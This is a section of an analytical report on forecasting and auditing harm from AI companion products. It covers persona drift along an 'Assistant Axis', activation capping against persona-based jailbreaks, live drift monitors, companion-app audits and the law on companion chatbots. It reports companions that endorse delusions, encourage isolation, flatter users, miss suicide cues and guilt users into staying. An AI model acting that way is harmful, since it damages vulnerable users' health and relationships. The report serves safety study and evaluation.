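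This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model near its default, but Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding replies, while Ding and colleagues measured answers to an unrelated question afterwards. A stated preference for Python, for example, is a change in the model's manner that does no harm. The size of the shift also depended heavily on the grader. Across the 57 sessions, five graders disagreed even about whether the average score had gone up or down.

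Ding and colleagues also tested some of the newest commercial models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed. If models differ this much, Parlour can't assume that a new model will drift like the old one. Lu and colleagues didn't test any frontier models or any models that reason before answering, so their results may not apply to the models that many companion products use.

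### Predicting the next position

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a user's message predicts the position of the model's next reply. They turned about 15,000 messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fitted a regression. The messages predicted the reply's position fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but barely predicted its change from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10.

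They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. This may be right, but the figures don't establish it. The analysis included all four kinds of conversation, so much of the higher R² could come from distinguishing coding questions from questions about consciousness. The lower R², for change in position, could arise because neighbouring messages tend to be alike. If a user sends ten sad messages in a row, the tenth predicts a low position but no change, because the model was already low after the ninth. A better test would predict the new position from the message and the previous position together.

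If they are right, Parlour could learn a good deal by replaying individual messages with their context, without simulating months of conversation. But forecasting drift would still largely mean predicting what users will write, which depends partly on the model's earlier replies.

### From position to harm

A change of position matters to a user only if it leads to worse replies. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, producing 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

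The further the model was from the assistant end after the opening, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value), so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the harmful response rate. Openings that left the model near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate also depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

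These were requests for dangerous help, and none tested whether a model would make a lonely user more dependent. Three of the paper's case studies come closer to this.

- A user told Qwen about a growing belief that it was becoming conscious. Qwen was cautious at first. Later, after the user mentioned that their family was worried, it told them that they weren't losing touch with reality.
- Another user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and then withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to stay with them forever, supported their idea of going off-grid, and missed a possible reference to suicide.
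- A third user became attached to Llama, which began to claim a special relationship with them. When the user talked about leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged it.

In all three cases, the model moved away from the assistant end as its replies got worse. The cases can't show how common such failures are, because a researcher or another model played a user likely to provoke them. They also don't show whether equally large movements are common in conversations that go well.

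### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the minimum position along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If an activation's position is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) is 0, and the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

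The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The minimum that worked best was close to the default assistant's average position. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, such attacks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so many would still succeed with it.

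The models appeared to lose little ability. Their scores on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, stayed about the same overall, and a few rose slightly. However, the researchers chose the best setting after comparing many on these same benchmarks, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

The researchers then replayed the case studies with capping. The capped models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Qwen stopped endorsing the user's delusions. The replays reused the original user's messages, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the better advice.

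A minimum chosen for English may not suit other languages. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default persona was below the English minimum in all 30 other languages they tested. Capping would therefore alter even ordinary replies in those languages, most of all in the languages with the least text on the web.

### Companions that belong far from the assistant

A vampire boyfriend on Parlour is meant to be very different from the default assistant, so an alarm for distance from that assistant would go off in nearly all of his conversations, good and bad. Capping the model at a minimum set to the assistant's usual position might make him safer, but it might also make him sound like customer support. None of the four benchmarks measured how well a capped model plays a character. In one encouraging example, capped Qwen still agreed to play a criminal broker but refused illegal requests or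 suggested legal alternatives.

Parlour can learn little about such characters from the drift experiment, because it started from the default assistant. A character may also drift in the opposite direction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models departed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds, or gradually went back to their default habits. One suggested cause is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. If the vampire turned back into a standard assistant, his position on the axis would rise. A monitor would count this as an improvement, but the user would see it as a fault.

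Other evidence suggests that a written description can keep a character stable. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters through complete replays of stories. With an explicit description, the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits stayed consistent, with no decline in the typical run. Without one, they gradually moved away from the intended persona. Parlour's characters all have descriptions, so they may stay consistent too, although replaying a story is different from months of conversation with a lonely user. Consistency also doesn't make a character safe. A girlfriend whose description says that she always takes the user's side could stay in character while encouraging him to drop his friends.

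Parlour would need to define a normal range for each character, or at least for each type of character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to use a range. It argues that a persona corresponds to a region of activation space, because a model's activations fluctuate from one token to the next even while its character stays the same. Parlour could collect conversations that reviewers consider good, and calculate the average position of the replies, μ, and their standard deviation, s. For a new reply at position x, the distance from normal is

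z = (x − μ) / s

Suppose the vampire's average is −4 and his standard deviation is 1. A reply at −4.5 is ordinary, but one at −8 has a z of −4, so something unusual may be happening. A reply at 0 has a z of 4 and should raise the same concern, even though it is closer to the assistant.

The range would have to be wide to limit false alarms. If positions follow a bell curve and Parlour flags every reply more than three standard deviations from the mean, it will flag about 0.27% of normal replies. At 20 million replies a day, that is about 54,000 false alarms a day.

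A single axis also can't separate an angel from a demon. Even together, all the directions in Lu and colleagues' persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat replies. They think the rest is probably related to the replies' content and grammar, which a safety monitor may not need. But it could include the difference between comforting a user and isolating them. Parlour could add other measurements, such as a persona vector for sycophancy. It would then have to check that harmful conversations leave the normal region, which none of these studies tested for companion characters.

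### Forecasting and live detection

Forecasting drift before release means predicting which conversations will cause a persona to drift, how far and how often. A company may be unable to do this even if it is good at measuring drift while a real user is talking to the model.

The evidence supports only a rough forecast. A developer with a model like these three can expect emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature to shift the model's persona more than coding does, and can concentrate testing accordingly. The developer can't predict from this evidence what share of users will receive a harmful reply, because the simulated conversations weren't a sample of real use. The developer also can't tell from it which user's conversation will go wrong.

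Detecting drift during a conversation is easier than predicting it, because the user's message has already arrived and the developer can measure the model's position on the axis directly. Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis this way, and the case studies support the idea. But Lu and colleagues don't report how many harmful conversations such a monitor would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag. Parlour would also need its supplier to run the monitor.

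To prevent harm, an alarm also has to come early enough. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's activations to estimate whether harmful text will begin within a set distance of the current point in a reply, which is a very short-range forecast. According to the paper, a monitor trained only to recognise danger can react to replies that are emotionally intense but appropriate, so the method adds a second signal for acceptable replies. A companion product would need something similar, because many of its good conversations are emotionally intense.

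Parlour and its supplier could test a monitor on old conversations, half of them ending in a harmful reply and half similar but harmless. They would count how often the monitor raised an alarm at least one turn before the harmful reply, and how often it raised false alarms in the harmless conversations. If the alarm usually came only with the harmful reply itself, a grader that reads the text might work just as well, and Parlour could run that without the supplier.

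## What do tests of companion products show, and what do they miss?

Parlour's supplier could test its model thoroughly and still know little about the companions users create with it, because characters and memories keep changing and Parlour may switch models. The warm manner people want from a companion can also make the model less accurate.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford measured this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer, then compared the errors the original and warm versions made on the same questions, including medical ones.

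The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on average and about 12 when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with a user's stated false belief. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, because models trained to be colder didn't show the same decline in accuracy. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

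Parlour makes its characters warm through their descriptions, not through training. When the Oxford researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt, accuracy fell by less than it did with training, and less consistently. Parlour should still test its medical questions on the model while it is playing a character, and word them as an upset user would. If the 12-point gap applied to the 1,000 conversations a day that mention stopping medicine, about 120 more of them would contain a wrong answer.

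### Five audits

Five studies from 2026 tested companion products, or models in similar roles. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze) tested Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, and Character.AI in conversations with simulated users. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues) and *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues) gave general models companion characters to play. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues) tested the models behind ordinary chatbots, without a companion character. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues) analysed real people's conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

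| Audit | Systems | Conversations | What the judge looked for | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | Replika and two Character.AI characters | Simulated, up to 15 turns per scenario | Replies that encourage or normalise something risky | GPT-5 |
| Liao and colleagues | Ten models | Simulated, 1 to 7 turns | 13 kinds of harm, from self-harm to infidelity | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine models | Simulated, up to 10 turns | 13 mental health risks, each scored from 1 to 10 | Two Claude models |
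| Shen and colleagues | Six models | Simulated, 30 days of up to 7 turns | 24 risks to development, each scored from 0 to 4 | An automated judge |
| Chu and colleagues | Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1 | Real, about 47,000 turns | The type of reply, not whether it was harmful | Gemini 3 Flash |

Four of the five tests scored harm or risk, but they used simulated users. The fifth had real users but only sorted the replies by type, so none of the tests measured harm in real users' conversations.

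### Harm from supportive replies

Juneja and Lomidze created nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and one belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Each spent 40 exchanges getting to know the app, then went through scenarios such as planning to skip meals or sharing bank details. The study used 25 scenarios in total.

The paper reports that 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful, although its separate rates for each type of user imply about 14.2%. On Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. These rates don't estimate prevalence, because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerable users and risky subjects.

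Nearly all of Replika's harmful replies supported the user or mirrored what the user had said, and hostility was rarely the problem. Overall, 91% of its replies did one or the other, and most of those did no harm. But after a user announced a risky plan, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, as were 60.3% of Character.AI's. For example, one user wanted to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to support the plan.

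The difference between the two apps is hard to interpret. Juneja and Lomidze tested only two characters on Character.AI, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided ones with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". That was a fair way to compare the apps, but the results show very little about the millions of characters that users have written.

### Obvious crises and quieter problems

Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario where a depressed user said others would be better off without them. When a depressed user wanted to withdraw from friends, 46.9% of its replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each of these rates appears to be based on only about 32 replies, but other audits found a similar pattern.

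Shen and colleagues simulated users aged 3 to 29 and had six models act as products, such as a tutor for schoolchildren and an emotional confidant for teenagers. The models did worst at encouraging young adults to make their own decisions (1.92 out of 4) and at connecting them with other people (2.06). They averaged above 3 on physical safety, crises and similar matters. When simulated teenagers tested the boundaries of intimacy, all six models did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with the most or the least vulnerable. Shen and colleagues suggest that open signs of distress trigger a model's safeguards, while subtler signs don't.

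In Liao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate of the ten models, at 3.8%, but it failed 27% of the tests for infidelity. A companion fails these tests if it does something its user could reasonably experience as cheating, such as declaring love for someone else. That could hurt a user who takes the relationship seriously, but it could also be part of a story the user enjoys. Because the overall rate counts infidelity the same as encouraging suicide, it is a poor measure of danger, and the separate rates are more useful.

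A developer that tests only for crises will therefore probably get too favourable an impression of its companion. The quieter faults are also harder to judge. In Liao and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed almost perfectly with human labels (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but it only had to decide whether a character had done one specified thing. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning a chatbot's replies were. The clinicians' scores correlated at only 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the automated judge's. The judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would, but neither level of agreement was high.

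Juneja and Lomidze report that GPT-5 matched their own labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges with Replika. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, a judge that called every exchange harmless would have matched about 85% of the labels.

### How the apps respond to real users

Chu and colleagues studied conversations from two sources. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 553 transcripts, and the researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Another 386 conversations came from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, which had a memory that carried over between sessions.

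A model sorted the users' messages into five types, such as distress about an outside event or about oneself, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated

π(a | s) = the probability of reply type a after message type s

They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the rewards that would best explain the chatbot's choices. Overall, it predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts did, but it was better for rare combinations.

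When users were distressed about themselves, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika tended to ask questions. Character.AI had no typical response, probably because the data combined more than a hundred characters. The average across those characters may not describe any one of them, and Parlour's average would have the same problem.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. The probability that it would answer this kind of distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It more often set a boundary or referred the user to outside help, and the mix of the five types of user message didn't change in a way that would explain this. Chu and colleagues consider the drop in questions a loss, because questions can keep a distressed person thinking instead of brooding. But a chatbot with a memory may ask less because it already has the answers, and a referral is sometimes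 the best response. A test in the first week would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior in the fourth, but the study didn't measure whether users were worse off.

### Do longer tests find more?

Liao and colleagues tested each model in 1,300 settings at four dialogue lengths. On average, the models failed in 9.8% of one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues, so a one-turn test would have missed many faults. But a longer dialogue also has more chances to fail, so the higher rate doesn't show that the companions became more dangerous as the conversation went on.

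The timing of the failures helps to separate these explanations. Combining the published figures gives the share of all seven-turn dialogues that first failed at each point:

| Turn | First failures, per turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 5.6% |
| 4–5 | 3.9% |
| 6–7 | 2.2% |

The risk of a first failure peaked early and then fell, perhaps partly because the most fragile settings fail first. Longer tests in this audit found more failures mainly because they gave each companion more chances to fail.

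Shen and colleagues followed their simulated users for much longer and concluded that short tests overestimate safety. Their main evidence is the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the first day's score. By day 30, this share had fallen from 100% to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model.

The share would have fallen even if nothing had deteriorated. Suppose a companion scores either 2 or 4 each day at random, with equal probability, so its long-run average is 3. Half of the trials start with a 4 and their averages soon fall below 4, while the other half start with a 2 and their averages stay at or above 2. The share therefore falls from 100% to about 50%, although the companion is as safe on day 30 as on day 1. The actual share averaged 47% across the six models.

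So this measure can't show that the companions became less safe. It does suggest that one day's score is a poor guide to the whole month, which is a good reason to run longer tests. Shen and colleagues found that their results settled after about 20 simulated days.

Weilnhammer and colleagues have better evidence of escalation because they scored each turn separately. The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations progressed, most steeply with simulated users with mania or psychosis. Some of this rise came from the simulated users, who were instructed to look for ways to provoke a failure. When the researchers replaced the message before the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply improved greatly.

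They also replaced that first bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. So a bad reply makes later ones worse, though only slightly in this test. For Parlour, which might have thousands of turns with the same user, even a small effect could matter.

### How realistic are simulated users?

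Clinicians rated 44% of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated exchanges as reading like genuine conversations, 36% as broadly plausible and only 1% as clearly artificial. Juneja and Lomidze had their simulated users fill in standard questionnaires, and the ones with depression, for instance, scored as depressed. But neither check shows whether simulated users react to a companion as real users would. If it suggests calling a friend, a real user might do it, get annoyed or change the subject, and simulated users might do each of these more or less often than real ones.

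The choice of simulated user can greatly affect the results. Liao and colleagues had four models play the user in the same 130 settings, with the same three companions. The overall failure rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%, depending on which model played the user. For one companion, GPT-4o mini, it ranged from 11.5% to 46.1%. For their main experiment, the researchers chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures, which makes sense for finding faults. But the 28.1% failure rate they found depends on how hard that user pushed, so it can't predict how often companions will fail with real users.

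Comparisons between companions are safer, as long as every companion faces the same users. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best, with an average score of 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concern. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, and they compared this with GPT-5's score of 3.02 from the original test. To rule out favouritism, they would have needed to retest the other chatbots with GPT-5 in those roles too.

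Liao and colleagues indirectly checked their simulations against real conversations. They trained a detector on the failures from the simulations and measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The detector scored 77 on new simulated conversations, but only 42 and 59 on two collections of real companion conversations. It still did better on the real conversations than the general safety filter it was built from, so training on the simulated failures helped. The lower scores suggest that real harmful conversations look rather different from simulated ones, although the people who labelled the real conversations may also have applied different standards.

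Parlour could check this more directly with the kind of data that Chu and colleagues used. It would count how often distressed users are still distressed one message after a follow-up question, among both real and simulated users. If the figures were 40% for real users and 80% for simulated ones, the simulated users would be staying distressed twice as often as real people, and any forecast based on them would probably be too pessimistic.

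Such checks cannot cover people and characters missing from the data. Juneja and Lomidze tested two neutral characters, Liao and colleagues used characters written by a language model, and Chu and colleagues excluded much of the role-play. So none of these audits did much to test user-written characters, the main attraction of an app like Parlour.

### A harmful conversation without a harmful reply

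Weilnhammer and colleagues warn about replies that each seem supportive but together strengthen whatever is keeping a person unwell. An invented case at Parlour shows how a grader that reads one reply at a time could miss the combined effect.

Tom, who is shy and recently divorced, talks to a character called Elin every evening. In the first week, he feels too tired for a friend's birthday party, and Elin tells him it's fine to rest. Two weeks later, he is nervous about a dinner with colleagues, and she says he doesn't owe anyone his evening. When his sister invites him for a weekend, Elin agrees that her house is stressful. When an old friend suggests a walk, she says he can always go another time. In the eighth week, he skips a family holiday, and Elin suggests they watch a film together.

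A grader checks each reply for encouraging isolation and finds none that does. Each judgment is correct, because a good friend might say any of these things to a tired person. But Tom has turned down five invitations in two months, and Elin has supported the decision every time.

Reading the whole conversation helps, but it may not show whether the companion has a fault. If a good companion would support staying at home 60% of the time, it would do so five times in a row with a probability of about 8% (0.6⁵), so Elin's record could be chance. Parlour would need to look at many users. If 200 of them mentioned five invitations each, a good companion would support staying at home about 600 times out of 1,000. If Parlour's characters did so 950 times, the company would have strong evidence of a fault, even though no grader had flagged a single reply.

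To find this fault, Parlour has to count something that is acceptable in any single reply and decide how often is too often, which makes the 60% figure a judgement about what good friends do.

This kind of harm may be less common than the example suggests. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, the average score of a conversation's turns correlated at 0.87 with the judge's score for the whole conversation, so most of what affected the judge's overall score was visible in individual turns. However, those conversations had at most ten turns, and the simulated user usually ended them after provoking a clear failure, while Tom's story continues for eight weeks without a clear failure.

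### From replies to effects on people

Elin's replies alone can't show whether she harmed Tom, who might have stayed at home anyway, and neither can a simulation. In Shen and colleagues' audit, a model updates the simulated user's attachment or anxiety at the end of each day, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated user therefore becomes dependent only if the model predicts that a person would.

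In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe one of the largest trials of how chatbots affect people. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

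The differences between the groups were small and would have been hard to guess from transcripts. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. A grader looking for emotional content would probably have considered the personal conversations riskier for both loneliness and dependence.

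People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes either, because every group used it.

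Small effects also require large trials. If d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly

n = 16 / d² people per group

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would matter across millions of users, requires about 1,600 people in each group. The MIT trial had about 327 people for each mode of conversation, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

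Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using the companion product Replika or playing word games. They found no significant effect on the participants' social lives. That is mildly reassuring, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Ten minutes a day is also much less than the heaviest users spend.

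In a newer set of trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues used steering to make a model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Across 3,532 participants, moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing, and people grew more attached to them over time, but extensive use had no discernible benefit for their emotional and social health. Parlour might still see this result as a success, since its usage would rise and its users would say they liked the character.

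This work comes closest to connecting a measurement inside a model with an effect on people. If other trials confirm the connection, a developer could measure how relationship-seeking a new persona is and roughly forecast how attached users will become. The forecast would apply to the average user and might not hold for Tom.

Studies also suggest that companions help people, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Maples and colleagues, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey relied on existing users' accounts of their own experience and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have recovered without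 the app. Reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how often companions do harm.

Audits that count only harmful replies leave such benefits out. A companion that changed the subject whenever a user was sad might get an excellent score but would be useless to the students in that survey. Weilnhammer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also scoring the therapeutic quality of the replies.

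When Parlour switches models, it could keep 1,600 volunteers on the old one, move another 1,600 to the new one, and ask both groups about their friends, sleep and loneliness for several months. This could reveal a modest change in the typical user's life, but it would probably miss a rare disaster. If the new model led to a suicide attempt by one user in 10,000, the expected number of such attempts in the new group would be 0.16.

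## Who can test a companion product before release, and who must?

Parlour could run that trial because it has users to ask, but it can't examine its model's activations because the supplier keeps the weights. Each forecasting method needs a different kind of access, and few organisations have them all.

### Who has access to what

Reading activations requires the network's weights. Replay requires past conversations, an audit with simulated users requires the finished product, and a trial requires people who agree to take part.

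| | Weights | Past conversations | Finished product before release | Users for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with its own app | Yes | Yes, apart from those users keep private | Yes | Yes |
| Companion firm on another company's model | No | Yes, once it has users | Yes | Yes, once it has users |
| Small developer on open weights | Yes | Few | Yes | Few |
| Regulator | Only with a legal power to demand them | Only with a legal power to demand them | Only with a legal power to demand it | Would have to recruit them |
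| Outside researcher | Only for open models | Public or donated ones, such as WildChat | Rarely | Yes, but usually after release |

Parlour and its supplier could test the product together, and Parlour has a legal reason to propose this. California's 2025 companion law treats any business that deploys a companion chatbot as its operator, even if another company built it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims therefore advises such businesses to revise their supplier contracts so that they can monitor conversations and learn how the safety protocols work.

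A regulator can also require companies to provide information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to explain what they had done to evaluate their chatbots as companions, JCOTS reports, but those chatbots were already on the market.

Some faults are so common that an outsider can find them by testing the finished product. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). In 37.4% of the replies, the companion emotionally manipulated the user, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. At that rate, ten test goodbyes have a 99% chance of exposing the fault, so any of these companies could have found it before release. De Freitas also found that such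 tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, so a company that judged its app by engagement would have had little reason to remove them.

### A companion app with 400 users

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of small companion platforms. One of them, Noé Campo, built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. When he spoke to the Bureau, the site had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in revenue.

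Campo could replay those messages through a new model, but he would learn little about rare faults. Even if every message were a separate test, finding no faults would only put an upper bound of 60 per 100,000 replies on the fault rate, which is about twice the rate of emotional reliance that OpenAI found in GPT-5.4. If he split his users into two groups for a trial, he could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

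Minh Luong's OpenCharacter was much larger, with 100,000 users by his account, but harder to test. Luong let users bring their own models, including open models whose safety training had been removed. The finished product therefore didn't exist until a user chose a character and a model, and Luong couldn't have tested every combination in advance.

Replay and monitoring also intrude on users' privacy. Seewa promised users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion, but Campo could read every conversation and see every uploaded photo. The site had tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate". Luong also read users' chats and called some of what he saw "quite disturbing".

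If Campo had kept his promise, he couldn't have replayed those chats. Developers can reduce this conflict by asking for consent, having software grade the conversations, and keeping only the counts. But someone still has to read a sample of the conversations to check the software's grades.

### When a firm can't predict the fault

In a staged release, a firm gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Parlour starts with 1% of its traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day. At one case in 100,000 conversations, the medication fault would appear about once every ten days. Parlour would need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with about seven hours after a full release.

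About three users would get the bad advice in that time either way. Staging helps after the firm finds the fault. If the repair takes five days, a full release would lead to about 50 more cases, compared with an average of 0.5 for a staged release.

Staged release works less well against harm that develops slowly. Tom's withdrawal from his friends took eight weeks, so a 30-day stage would have ended about halfway through. Parlour would also have to keep each user on the same version throughout, or it couldn't tell which version had affected them.

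Live monitoring can work faster, because a filter can block a reply before the user sees it. But it catches only faults that someone has defined, and usually only those visible in a short stretch of text. Checking its false alarms also takes a lot of staff time. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of Parlour's 20 million daily replies, staff have 2,000 to read each day, which at two minutes each would take more than eight people working full time. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania, told the Bureau that he and his wife read the flagged content themselves.

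Limits on conversation length don't require predicting what a product will do, since they reduce exposure even to faults that nobody has noticed. Luong said that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. A two-hour daily limit wouldn't affect the average user and would reduce the heaviest users' time by a third to a half. It wouldn't help Tom if he spent only an hour with Elin each evening.

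Age limits also don't require predicting what a product will do, but they don't protect adults, and they depend on knowing which users are children. The Bureau found that many platforms asked users only to tick a box to confirm their age.

Rollback, or restoring the previous version, comes last because someone must first notice the fault. OpenAI took about five days to withdraw the GPT-4o update, even though its flattery was fairly obvious. Parlour might be unable to roll back at all if its supplier had retired the old model, whereas a developer using open weights can keep the old file.

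Stored memories are another problem. If a new model spends a month telling users that their friends don't understand them, notes from those conversations will still be in memory when Parlour switches back to the old model. Parlour could restore a copy of the memories from before the change, but every companion would then lose a month of information about its user.

### What the law requires before launch

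Of these laws, only China's already requires a safety assessment at launch. Five Chinese government agencies issued the rules on human-like interaction services in April 2026, effective 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

China's interim rules on humanlike interactive AI services require providers to assess their services and send a report to the provincial internet regulator, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation. A provider must do this when it launches a service or adds related features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Risks to national security or the public interest also require an assessment.

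Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the launch requirement as a duty to complete the assessment before launch. App stores must also check the assessment before they list an app.

The assessment must include the provider's safety measures, its training data, how it handles users in crisis, and its protections for children and older people. But the rules don't specify any test of the companion's replies or set a maximum failure rate. The assessment must also cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles complaints, but there is little evidence on either before a new product has users.

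The rules prohibit pandering to users in ways that cause emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. A provider could break this rule without knowing it, because the rules do not explicitly require providers to measure how often their companions encourage dependence.

Most of the other duties apply after launch. Providers must respond when a user is in crisis, remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and restrict or suspend the service if they discover a major safety risk. Provincial regulators review the reports each year and can inspect a provider if necessary. The rules encourage providers to test their services in a government-backed sandbox but don't require it. Fines under the rules themselves can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

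In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 propose adding a risk evaluation before launch, which suggests that they don't consider the current assessment sufficient.

New York's companion law requires less. It prohibits operating an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A company therefore needs a protocol in place at launch, but the law doesn't require evidence of how often the protocol works.

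California's SB 243, also from 2025, is similar. An operator can't let a companion talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish the details, according to Plural Policy. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year on its protocols and the number of times it referred users to crisis services, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The number of referrals is hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that few users were in distress or that the software missed most of them.

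According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The count would have given direct evidence of the chatbot's behaviour, but only after release. The final law includes neither requirement. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers changed the bill at the industry's request.

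California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot. A June digest of the bill from CalMatters says this duty starts in July 2027 and also covers chatbots that an operator has substantially modified. The assessment must summarise "any evaluation of each covered harm". That phrase alone doesn't make clear whether operators must run such evaluations or only report those they have chosen to run.

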